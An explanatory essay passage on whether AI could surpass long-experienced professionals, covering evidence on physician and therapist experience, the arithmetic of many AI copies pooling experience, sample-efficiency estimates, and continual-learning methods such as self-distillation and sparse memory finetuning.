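*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) measured deaths directly. It covered 736,537 hospital admissions of patients aged 65 and over between 2011 and 2014. The patients were treated by 18,854 hospitalists, general physicians who treat only people in hospital. Hospitalists work in shifts, so which one a patient gets depends largely on the day the patient arrives. Older doctors were therefore unlikely to be getting sicker patients, and the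 patients' recorded characteristics were similar across doctors of different ages. The researchers also compared doctors within the same hospital.

| Doctor's age | Patients who died within 30 days, after adjustment |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% |
| 40–49 | 11.1% |
| 50–59 | 11.3% |
| 60 and over | 12.1% |

Doctors with forty years of experience would be in the last row. If the doctors cause the difference between the top and bottom rows, one more patient dies for every 77 treated by a doctor over 60 instead of a doctor under 40. A patient's odds of death were 3% higher for each extra ten years of the doctor's age before 60, and 22% higher for each extra ten years after that.

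Among doctors with more than about 200 admissions a year, patient mortality was not associated with the doctor's age, and these doctors' patients had the lowest mortality overall. Among doctors with fewer than 90 admissions a year, a patient's odds of death rose by 19% for each additional decade of the doctor's age. In the middle group, the odds rose by 6%.

One reading is that regular practice preserves skill, but Tsugawa and colleagues point out that doctors whose skills are declining may instead choose lighter workloads or be steered towards them. Among the busiest doctors, the older ones did not have lower patient death rates than the younger ones, despite their extra decades of experience.

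### Surgeons

In medicine, long experience seems to help surgeons most. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies covering 7.3 million patients. In the 14 studies of surgeons, patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, and some studies found more complications among patients of younger surgeons. The three studies of non-surgical care gave some evidence that patients of younger doctors had lower mortality, as in the hospitalist study.

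The meta-analysis *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* found that mortality among the oldest surgeons' patients was 1.14 times that among middle-aged surgeons' patients. For young surgeons' patients, it was 1.02 times. The comparison between the oldest and youngest surgeons was too uncertain to show which group did better. Major complications did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

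These two findings could both be right if surgeons improve into middle age and decline somewhat near the end of their careers. The studies that Heybati and colleagues reviewed put the start of "older" anywhere between 45 and 65, so a surgeon of 50 counts as older in some studies but not in others. The evidence is weak, because all 17 studies were observational and Heybati and colleagues judged seven of them to have a severe or critical risk of bias. It is reasonable to think that an experienced surgeon would be harder for an AI to surpass than a new one, but there is no good evidence that surgeons with forty years of experience are better than those with twenty.

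### Therapists followed over time

Studies that compare younger and older doctors at one time can't show whether any individual doctor improved. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) instead followed the same therapists over time, using records from the counselling centre of a large American university, where 170 therapists had treated 6,591 patients. Before each session, patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and ability to cope with work or study. The researchers compared each patient's first and last scores and checked whether therapists' patients improved more as the therapists gained experience.

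On average, therapists' patients improved slightly less as the therapists gained experience. The typical patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), but the improvement shrank by 0.012 for each year the therapist had worked at the centre. That amounts to about one fewer success per 148 patients each year. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for the severity of patients' problems, the length of treatment, and the therapist's age and caseload. Experience did seem to help therapists keep patients from leaving after only one or two sessions.

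"No improvement" is a safer conclusion than "slow decline". The data covered under five years per therapist on average, far short of forty, although some therapists began with decades of experience and Goldberg and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the trend. Differences between therapists accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much patients improved, so the questionnaire might miss a real but modest gain in skill. Of the 170 therapists, 67 showed some improvement over time, but half of the 170 had 19 patients or fewer, so some of those trends will be due to chance. The replication database FORRT, in *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, lists a 2022 replication in which Germer and colleagues largely found no association between experience and results.

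Goldberg and colleagues, however, cite a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom felt that they had developed over their careers. The survey included highly experienced therapists in private practice, who may really have improved more than those at a university centre. But therapists tend to overestimate how effective they are and often fail to notice when a patient is getting worse.

The therapists at the university could look at their patients' scores whenever they liked and decide for themselves how to use them. In a separate study published the same year, Goldberg and many of the same researchers looked at a clinic with a clearer system for giving therapists informative feedback, and found signs that therapists can improve with experience. If that is right, the flat results at the university may reflect how therapists usually work more than how much they could learn.

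### What else changes during a career

A doctor in her sixties is older as well as more experienced than one in her thirties. As people age, they find it harder to recall what they know and to learn new skills, according to *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?* A doctor might keep learning from her patients while getting worse for other reasons, and a study of deaths would record only the combined effect. That is enough to judge whether an AI can outperform her, because the combined effect is what her patients experience, but it doesn't show how much her experience helps. An AI system's memory doesn't decline with age, so a decline among older doctors is no evidence that an AI would stop benefiting from more cases.

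Older doctors also trained in a different period. Hospital medicine became a recognised specialty in the United States only in the 1990s, so many of the older hospitalists in the study by Tsugawa and colleagues probably began in primary care and switched later. The younger ones trained for hospital work from the start, with more emphasis on teamwork and safe handovers between shifts. Tsugawa and colleagues think this difference in training is as likely as a decline in skill to explain why the older doctors' patients died at a higher rate. If training is the explanation, today's younger hospitalists may keep their lower patient death rates when they reach 60.

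In many occupations, senior people get the hardest work, so their raw results understate their skill. This is much less of a problem for hospitalists, because the shift rota largely determines which patients they see. Most studies of surgeons can't rely on a rota and have to adjust for what the records show about each patient, but the records may leave out what worried the referring doctor.

People leaving a profession can bias the results the other way, making experience seem more helpful than it is. Suppose ten advisers start at a firm together. Five each get 80% of their returns accepted without correction and the other five get 90%, for an average of 85%. Over the next twenty years, four of the weaker advisers leave and nobody who stays improves. The remaining six average just over 88%. Anyone comparing them with ten new advisers who average 85% would conclude that twenty years of experience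 had added three points. Following individuals, as Goldberg and colleagues did, avoids this mistake but takes a long time. No study described here followed the same professionals for forty years.

### When experience can teach

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in human judgement, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuition worked well. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they tried to work out when each of them was right. They agreed that whether to trust an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities.

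An environment is predictable in their sense if the things an expert can observe are reliably related to what happens next. It can still involve a lot of luck. A good poker player loses many hands, but the same kinds of play keep improving her chances, so she can learn them. Collins, in *Expertise*, gives the stock market as an example of an unpredictable environment. If prices already reflect what the public knows, a stock picker can study that information for forty years without finding a reliable pattern in it.

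Besides a regular environment, people need long practice and quick, clear feedback. A surgeon who damages a blood vessel sees the bleeding at once. A hospital doctor who sends a patient home too early may never hear that the patient went to another hospital a week later. Therapists can see that a patient is improving, but they can't easily tell which of the things they said in the past month helped, or whether the patient would have recovered anyway. These differences fit the results for the three groups, although none of the studies tested whether feedback was the cause. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and people can still do well in an irregular environment by using a formula or looking up the statistics.

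James Shanteau reached a similar conclusion in 1992 after reviewing research on experts in many occupations. He found that weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors performed well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers and people who select staff performed poorly, and doctors, nurses and auditors did well on some tasks and badly on others. The successful groups mostly judge physical things or follow stable rules, face similar problems repeatedly and find out how they did. The unsuccessful groups mostly predict what people will do, often with little feedback.

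Shanteau's lists are a useful rough guide, but they describe how well experienced people perform, not how much they gained from their later years. They also group very different tasks under one job title. For example, an accountant can learn more easily from checking a set of books than from guessing whether a client's business will survive.

### Where a veteran is hard to beat

Veterans should have their largest advantage on problems that come up rarely and have a clear result. Suppose two kinds of job each take 100 minutes the first time, and improvement follows the power law with b again at 0.32. One job comes up fifty times a year. An adviser can do it in about 14 minutes after ten years and about 9 after forty, so the extra thirty years save five minutes. The other comes up once in ten years, like the repairs at the electric utilities that Hoffman described. Someone with ten years of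 experience has done it once, in 100 minutes. Someone with forty years has done it four times, and the latest took 64 minutes, which is 36 fewer. In practice, she may have forgotten some of what she learned in between, and the equipment may have changed. But where the work stays much the same, only a long career gives one person several chances at a rare problem.

The studies of doctors and therapists would mostly miss this kind of advantage, because they average over many cases, most of them common. A doctor who once saw a rare poisoning might save the next patient who has it, but a death rate based on hundreds of thousands of admissions would hardly change. So the flat results are good evidence that long experience adds little to routine work in those jobs, but weak evidence about exceptional cases. The averages also don't show how widely ability varies among doctors of the same age. The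 best surgeon or diagnostician of 65 may be far better than a typical colleague of any age.

Veterans are likely to be hard to match in surgery and other skilled work where people can see the results of what they do, especially on unusual problems. In jobs with weak feedback, or where knowledge goes out of date quickly, forty years of experience may be no harder to match than ten. Such work still takes skill. The therapists whose results stayed flat helped patients about as much as therapists in clinical trials do. But an AI that beats the longest-serving people in such a job may not have beaten the best group in it. For example, if an AI treated the same patients as the hospitalists and 11.5% of them died within 30 days, it would have a better record than the average doctor over 60 but a worse one than the average doctor in every younger age group.

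## Could many AI copies gather more experience than one career holds?

Over a forty-year career, a professional has about four chances to learn from a problem that comes up once in ten years. If 100,000 copies of one AI system did the same job, some would meet that problem every day, and each could benefit from what the others learned. Patel's argument for superhuman expertise depends on this sharing. In his 2025 essay at Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that AIs able to learn on the job could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. He thought it might soon become a superintelligence, even if nobody improved the algorithms further.

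*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* includes a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents could do different jobs, then bring what they learned back to a central "hive mind" model, which would train on all of it together. In *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, Forbus imagines AI assistants to doctors, lawyers and engineers building a shared library of experience larger than any person could acquire.

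Robots have already pooled their experience on a small scale. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots shared one neural network that controlled their movements. A person marked each attempt at a task as a success or a failure. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of camera and joint data from shortly before the end of the attempt and looked for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet. It then trained the shared network more heavily on what the successful robots had done. On a phone-packaging task, failures fell from 25 in 120 trials to 2 in 120, on two robots that had contributed no training data. Larger fleets generally improved more when each robot spent the same amount of time collecting data. But experts had first trained the network with demonstrations and corrections, and an operator could tell whether each attempt had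 worked as soon as it ended.

### Counting the hours

Suppose a career is 80,000 hours (40 years of 2,000 hours each) and 100,000 copies of an AI work around the clock. In a year, the copies would work 876 million hours, the equivalent of 10,950 careers. If the AI learned as much from an hour of work as a person does, the copies would together gain a career's worth of experience in 48 minutes.

Current models learn far less from each example. Researchers call the amount a learner improves per unit of experience its sample efficiency, and in June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast put that of AI models during training at a millionth of a person's. The time a fleet needs to match one career is:

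years = 80,000 ÷ (number of copies × 8,760 × efficiency relative to a person)

| Efficiency relative to a person | Human-equivalent hours per year | Time for 100,000 copies to match a career |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 876 | 91 years |
| 1/100,000 | 8,760 | 9 years |
| 1/10,000 | 87,600 | 11 months |
| 1/1,000 | 876,000 | 33 days |

If Patel's figure is right, the fleet would take longer than the veteran did to learn as much. If it learned a ten-thousandth as efficiently as a human, it would match her within a year. Even at Patel's figure, about nine million copies could match her in a year if there were enough work for them all.

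Finding that much work could be difficult. Even the smaller fleet would need as many hours of work as 438,000 full-time professionals, and a specialty with 5,000 practitioners could not supply them. The calculation also assumes that a copy does no more in an hour than a person does. A faster copy would gain experience faster, except where it had to wait for clients, laboratories or courts.

More hours of experience don't always bring more skill. If the later decades of a career add little, as they seem to in several branches of medicine, the copies might need to match only the first ten years. That would take them 23 years if they learned a millionth as efficiently as humans, and less than three months if they learned a ten-thousandth as efficiently. The model would also start with whatever it had learned before release.

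### How large is the efficiency gap?

Patel explains the one-in-a-million figure in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in around 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure and 100 trillion is 500,000 times, so a million is towards the top of the range these numbers support. The comparison also ignores how much each learner ends up knowing. A leading model can discuss tax law and write code in dozens of programming languages, which few eighteen-year-olds can do, so some of the extra text gave the model extra knowledge.

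Patel's driving example comes closest to supporting the figure of one ten-thousandth. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data to train their self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's previous sixteen years of life. He puts the overall human advantage at "thousands to millions".

Games give a similarly wide range. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar imitated about 18 years of human StarCraft II games, then played the equivalent of 13,300 years against itself to reach Grandmaster level. A person can become competitive in well under a year. This suggests that AlphaStar needed more than 10,000 times as much experience as a person, although "competitive" may be some way below Grandmaster level.

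For Go, the gap looks much smaller. A person would need an estimated 6,800 years, or about 170 forty-year careers, to match AlphaGo's exposure to the game. Forbus estimates close to 4,800 years, or 120 careers, for the 21 million games that AlphaZero played in training. Both programs became better than the best human players. The estimates depend on how much Go one assumes a person plays in a year, but they show that a learner can be hundreds of times less efficient than people and still overtake them if it can easily get thousands of years of practice.

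The essay on LessWrong argues that most of the apparent gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who starts driving lessons already understands objects, roads and other people's intentions. The essay describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed the visual cues that helped players recognize things like ladders and monsters in a simple video game. The time people needed to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. The essay also argues that a child's sensory input, counted as tokens, might match or exceed a leading model's training data.

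On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of this information yet are just as intelligent. He adds that models still need large amounts of data for each new skill after they have learned language and general facts, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. In the comments on the LessWrong essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes similarly objects that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds, then practise driving for 30 hours and drive as well as a person. So a gap remains after allowing for a person's head start, though its size is uncertain.

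Making models bigger would help only up to a point. The standard formula for a model's errors has separate terms for model size and training data, so a bigger model can't remove the errors that come from too little data. Patel calculates that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data as today's models to perform as well as they do.

Changing the learning method may do more. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each of 749 programming tasks repeatedly with its earlier attempts in view, then trained its weights to retain the lessons. Its success rate without those records rose from 5.3% to 51.4%. A standard reinforcement-learning method reached only 17.7% after 9.6 times as many attempts. On six text-adventure games, the standard method used 57.2 times as many attempts and still scored lower.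 These results show that the efficiency gap depends heavily on how the system learns. But the model was tested on the tasks it had practised, so we can't tell from them how well it would handle a new client.

Long professional tasks may be harder to learn from than these. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model learning by reinforcement from its longest chains of reasoning gains less than one bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer, from each additional 10,000 tokens.

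None of these estimates measures how quickly an AI learns a profession by practising it. A millionth is a reasonable pessimistic figure for ordinary training, and a ten-thousandth has some support from driving and StarCraft. If researchers closed the gap, the 48-minute figure would apply in principle. But Greenblatt warns in his reply at Dwarkesh Podcast that efficient learning might need so much computing power that progress would be slower.

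### Results that take five years

Running more copies of an AI can't make a result arrive sooner. Suppose a tax adviser sets up a trust for a family business and has to wait five years to learn whether the tax authority accepts it. If she bases each new design on the result of the last, she can complete at most eight rounds in forty years.

A fleet that set up its first trusts in 2027 would get its first results in 2032 and would also finish its eighth round in 2067. But in each round, the fleet might test fifty designs, each on thousands of families, while the adviser tested two. If people had already thought of all fifty, the fleet could find the best of them after one round. If someone thought of a better design only after seeing why the first fifty failed, the fleet would need another five years to test it.

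Thousands of results from the same five years can also contain less information than their number suggests. If the tax authority became stricter in 2030, every trust in the round would be affected. Statisticians estimate how many independent results such a group is worth with this formula:

independent results = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of results and r is the correlation between any two of them. If r is only 0.01, 1,000 results are worth about 91 independent ones, and 100,000 are worth about 100. So the fleet would learn almost nothing more from the extra 99,000 about how such trusts do in general. Those results would be more useful for comparing two designs, because the stricter policy would have affected both.

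In some fields, copies of an AI can't try many things at once. The Dwarkesh Podcast cites winning an election and building a business, where nobody can rerun the same situation a thousand times to see which decision mattered. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argued that tens of thousands of copies could together learn many jobs faster than people, even if they needed 1,000 times as much data. The same reader made an exception for winning wars, because nobody could send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

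Old records can remove much of the wait. An AI could study twenty years of closed files in days, see the results of four successive five-year rounds, and learn much of what the profession has learned from its own decisions. But the files can't show what would have happened if advisers had tried something else. They may also leave out why an adviser made a choice, and some older results will reflect rules that no longer apply. The AI would still have to wait five years for the results of a new strategy.

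*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes recording people at work. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, an AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. But Forethought assumes that AI will by then learn at least as efficiently as people, because AI researchers will have invented better methods. If an AI learned only a millionth as efficiently, it would learn as much from 300 working years as a person does in 36 minutes. The recordings would also show thousands of decisions but none of the results that took five years to arrive.

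Simulation can replace real experience where the simulator is accurate. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that EfficientZero V2, a program that tries out moves in its own learned model of a game, beat the human baseline on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. The program still did badly on some games where rewards were rare and took a long time to reach. A simulator of the tax authority would have to predict the authority's decisions five years ahead, which is what the fleet is trying to learn.

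### The same lesson many times over

Much of what the copies see will be repetition. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expects diminishing returns from adding more copies. He suggests that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed.

How soon the returns diminish depends on how rare the useful cases are. In the example above, 1,000 copies would meet a once-in-ten-years problem 438 times a year, and 100,000 copies would meet it 43,800 times, but the extra encounters might add little. By contrast, if a problem comes up once in 10,000 working years, a veteran has less than half a percent chance of ever seeing it. A fleet of 1,000 copies would see it about once every two years, and 100,000 copies would see it 44 times a year. A large fleet could therefore gain experience that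 no individual has, but it would help only if the AI could learn from a few dozen examples.

Other lessons are useful in only one place. Knowing which of one firm's clients send their receipts late doesn't help copies working elsewhere. Cursor's autocomplete model has more than 400 million requests a day to learn from, but even it gives every user the same update. On Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that this is because current training methods need too much data for a model to learn something different for each user. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested AI agents that shared memories across users. Sharing helped most when an agent had no relevant experience with its own user, but larger pools of memories did not necessarily improve performance.

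### Who would share the data?

A tax firm's files contain its clients' secrets and much of the knowledge its competitors lack. Many firms will refuse to let an AI company learn from such data and then sell the improved system to their rivals. Forethought describes refusal as the default today and says the winning sales pitch to businesses is "we will never train on your data".

Separating the data would undo most of the advantage of having many copies. Suppose 1,000 firms each use 100 of the 100,000 copies and share no data. If the copies learn a ten-thousandth as efficiently as a person, each firm's copies would need 913 years to match a career, whereas all 100,000 copies sharing data would need 11 months. To match it in 11 months, each firm's copies would have to learn about a tenth as efficiently as a person.

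Forethought expects commercial pressure to overcome much of this resistance. AI companies could offer to pay a firm more for its data, perhaps in shares, than it expects to earn in future profits. Or they could train a system that only that firm may use, though Forethought accepts that keeping the data separate would slow learning. Employees may also resist training their replacements, and the law may delay some uses of customer data, although Forethought doubts that this will be a major obstacle. Professions with strict confidentiality duties, such as law and medicine, seem likely to move more slowly than most.

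Agents could instead share lessons with the confidential details removed. *XferAgent* (2026) describes a system that does this and keeps each agent's original tasks private. Its agents did better than ones using representative memory systems, but the system does not formally guarantee privacy. Removing details can also make a lesson less useful. For example, a family's unusual trust may have worked only because of circumstances that could identify the family.

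### A career in tokens

Models learn much more efficiently from the text they are reading than from training, so a single copy might keep its whole experience in that text. By one informal estimate, a person reads or thinks roughly 40,000 tokens a day. At 250 working days a year, that is 5 million tokens in six months and 400 million in a forty-year career. Commercial models commonly accept up to about a million tokens at once, or 25 working days' worth. Six months of work is only five times that limit, so it may soon fit, but a career is 400 times the limit.

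Memory is one obstacle to pooling the experience of many copies. Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, according to a calculation by Dwarkesh Podcast. At that rate, a career would take up 128 terabytes, roughly nine times the memory of the chips in one of Nvidia's 72-chip server racks. Newer designs can store context more compactly, but a fleet's pooled experience would be far larger than one career's. If each copy took in tokens at the human rate of 5,000 an hour, 100,000 copies would produce about 4.4 trillion tokens of experience a year. To pool that experience, the copies would have to condense it into shared notes or train it into the model's weights.

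## How can an AI keep what it learns on the job?

Suppose the AI at the tax firm is preparing a return for a garden centre. Most of the firm's clients count a gift voucher as income on the day they sell it, but the garden centre counts it only when a customer spends it. The AI assumes this is a mistake and adds the unspent vouchers to the year's income. The partner who reviews the return changes it back and explains that the tax authority agreed to this method after an inspection some years ago.

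The AI could learn a fact about the garden centre from the correction. It could also learn a habit that would help with any client, which is to ask about past agreements with the tax authority before correcting something that looks odd. A frozen model with no memory loses both when the session ends.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of learning across professional tasks, gives a general rule for what happens when a system does keep a lesson:

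(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and s for anything useful that the harness (the software around the model) keeps outside them, such as notes and saved procedures. The new experience is e, in this case the draft return and the partner's correction. U is the update procedure, which uses e to produce new weights, new stored state or both. If the weights are frozen, only s changes. A bad update procedure could make the AI worse at its job.

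### Four ways to store a correction

The simplest option is to keep the whole exchange in the model's context, the text it is reading. The model can then use the partner's exact words, including the reason, on the next question about vouchers, and perhaps on a similar question about another client. But as Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) explain in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, a standard model has to scan all the earlier text for each new token, so each token takes more computation as the record grows.

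The context also fills up. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tried two ways of handling this when they replayed an AI's past attempts in its context. One is to drop the oldest records, but then the AI eventually loses the garden centre's rule. The other is to stop adding records, which means the AI never learns the rules of later clients. A model may also use a long context less well than a short one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this may happen when developers train a model on shorter texts than it has to handle in use.

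External memory is another option, and it takes less compute. The AI writes a note that the garden centre, by agreement with the tax authority, counts vouchers when customers spend them. The harness adds this note, a few dozen tokens long, to the context whenever the AI opens that client's accounts. People can read, correct or delete the note, and a newer model can use it as soon as the firm installs that model. How far the lesson generalises depends on what the AI wrote and when the harness retrieves it. A note filed under the garden centre won't help with a bicycle shop that has a similar agreement, unless the AI also writes a general reminder to ask. The AI might also leave out the reason for the rule, or keep applying the rule after the agreement has ended.

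The firm's software could instead train the model on the correction soon after the partner makes it. This stores the lesson as small changes to many weights, so the model can apply it without looking anything up. Training on many such corrections might also teach it to ask about agreements. Training takes more computation than saving a note, and a firm that wants its own version of the model has to store the changed weights separately. The main drawback, according to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), is that benchmark results and integration tests, like the safety tests Choi mentioned, no longer certify the model once its weights have changed. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, also warns that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users.

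A change to the weights is also hard to inspect. The partner can't easily tell whether the model has learned to ask about agreements or has learned to leave out unspent vouchers, which would be wrong for most of the firm's clients.

Finally, developers can collect records of the AI's work and periodically retrain the model on them. Cursor does this with its autocomplete model. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed said that training on a single example damages the model's earlier knowledge, and that using a large batch from many users helps to protect it. One correction from a garden centre would have almost no effect in such a batch, so retraining is better suited to lessons that come up at many firms. The AI may also repeat its mistake until the next version is ready.

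A firm could combine these methods. The AI could start using a note about the garden centre the next day, while its developer collected similar corrections for the next model.

### Why a new lesson can damage old ones

According to *Continual Learning Exam*, researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned first. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, happens because the network uses the same weights for many purposes. It can occur even in a network with only two weights.

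Suppose the network predicts what share of a client's unspent vouchers to count as income. Its prediction is w₁ for an ordinary client and w₁ + w₂ for the garden centre. It starts with w₁ at 1 and w₂ at 0, so it counts all the vouchers for everyone. That is right for ordinary clients, but the garden centre's share should be 0. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Both weights affect the garden centre's prediction equally, so training lowers them by the same amount until that prediction is right.

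| | w₁ | w₂ | Ordinary client (should be 1) | Garden centre (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After training on the garden centre | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weights that would suit both | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The network now gives the right answer for the garden centre but counts only half of everyone else's vouchers. It had enough capacity to handle both correctly, but the training did nothing to keep w₁ from changing.

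One standard remedy, called replay, mixes old examples into the new training. Here, that would mean including some ordinary clients, which would move the weights towards 1 and −1. Another remedy, regularisation, limits changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on, so most of the change would be to w₂. Developers can also add new weights for each new task. Replay is effective, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a model with more experience has more to replay every time it learns something.

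A network that trains for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. According to Sutton, a network's random starting weights give it a variety of features to build on, and standard training gradually uses up this variety. In 2024, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published a remedy called continual backprop in Nature. It keeps adding units with new random weights, and ordinary training then determines which of them are useful.

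Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". Besides adding new units, he would give every weight its own step size, which sets how much the weight changes in response to an example, and have the network learn those step sizes. In the two-weight network, w₁ would have a tiny step size and w₂ a large one. Javed added that developers couldn't apply this to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn as well as what to know. Sutton hopes to achieve this in the next couple of years, so the cure has not yet been demonstrated in large language models.

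### Learning from a copy that has seen the answer

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, describe a method that works on existing language models. It relies on the fact that a model often does better with a worked example in its context. For the garden centre, training would go as follows:

1. The software gives the model a question together with an expert's answer, such as the partner's corrected return. This copy of the model is the teacher.
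2. Another copy, the student, gets only the question and writes its own answer.
3. At each token of the student's answer, the software compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the possible next tokens.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

The measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a student with probabilities P and a teacher with probabilities Q, it is:

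D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) ÷ Q(y))

Suppose the student gives a 90% probability to adding the vouchers and 10% to leaving them out, while the teacher gives 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(4.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.125), or about 1.15. It would be zero if their probabilities matched. Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results by swapping the student's and teacher's probabilities in the formula.

With supervised fine-tuning, the usual alternative to self-distillation, the model may pick up the expert's phrasing and answer length along with the lesson, which changes its behaviour more than necessary. In self-distillation, the model practises on answers it wrote itself. On a test of software tool use, a worked example raised the model's success rate from 42% to 100%, yet its answers diverged less from the original model's than a fine-tuned model's did (0.68 against 1.26).

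Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with about 7 billion weights on three skills in turn: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. The model kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones when it was trained with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell once it started training on the next.

They also tested the model on new facts, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after its training data ended. Some questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

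| Method | Fully correct answers | Accuracy on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the new facts | 0% | 0% |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation's biggest advantage over fine-tuning was on the indirect questions. Answering one is like remembering to use the garden centre's voucher rule when estimating next year's tax bill, rather than just reciting the rule. But a model given the right article did slightly better than any model trained on the facts. The researchers supplied that article every time, whereas an AI at work would have to find it.

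Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and roughly four times as long. It did worse than fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, which was too poor at learning from examples to be a good teacher. It beat fine-tuning by four points with 7 billion weights and by seven with 14 billion, so it may work better still on the much larger models that companies sell. It did not prevent all forgetting. The method also needs good demonstrations, which a partner's hurried corrections may not provide.

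*Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a later mathematical analysis, finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning when a model learns a single task. This suggests that self-distillation mainly helps a model keep earlier skills, although Shenfeld and colleagues also measured better performance on the new ones. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original method trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities completely. This is risky if the partner's correction was wrong.

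### Changing a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues reduce forgetting by changing very little of the model. They replace part of a language model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots whose contents training can adjust. The model looks up only a few of these slots for each token. To teach it a fact, the software follows these steps:

1. It gives the model many paraphrases of the fact and counts which slots the model looks up.
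2. It compares these counts with the slots that the model uses on 1,000 batches of ordinary text.
3. It trains the slots that are most specific to the new fact (500 of them in the main test of single facts) and leaves everything else frozen.

To find those slots, it gives each one a score:

score = share of lookups × ln((B + 1) ÷ (b + 1))

B is the number of ordinary batches, and b is how many of them used the slot. Suppose one slot gets 10% of the lookups for the voucher rule, but the model also uses it in 999 of 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is about 0.0001, and it probably does something general, such as helping with grammar. Another slot gets only 1% of the lookups but is used in only nine ordinary batches. Its score is about 0.046, so the software would change that slot first. In the two-weight network, this would mean changing w₂ and leaving w₁ unchanged.

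Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, then measured how far its score fell on a different set of questions. The score fell 89% after training all the weights and 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on set of weights. With sparse memory finetuning, it fell 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well.

That is a big improvement, but 11% is still a lot to lose for 1,000 facts. If the model lost another 11% of what remained with every further 1,000, it would have less than a third of its original score after 10,000. The experiment doesn't show whether losses would add up this way, which would be important to know before using the method for years of work. The tests also covered only facts, so they don't show whether memory slots could store a habit such as asking about agreements. *Improving Sparse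 Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports minimal forgetting, and it adds memory layers to already-trained models, which could make the method much easier to adopt.

### Learning while reading

Tandon and colleagues built a model that trains itself on a text as it reads. It keeps an exact record of only the most recent 8,000 tokens or so, and has to compress anything earlier into its weights. After reading about 1,000 tokens, it checks how well it predicted them and updates its weights:

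Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × average gradient

W stands for the weights that can change, and i counts the batches of text. The gradient measures how the prediction error would change with each weight, and η is the step size. Only the last quarter of the model's layers change. Each of these layers also has a frozen part, which protects what the model learned in its original training.

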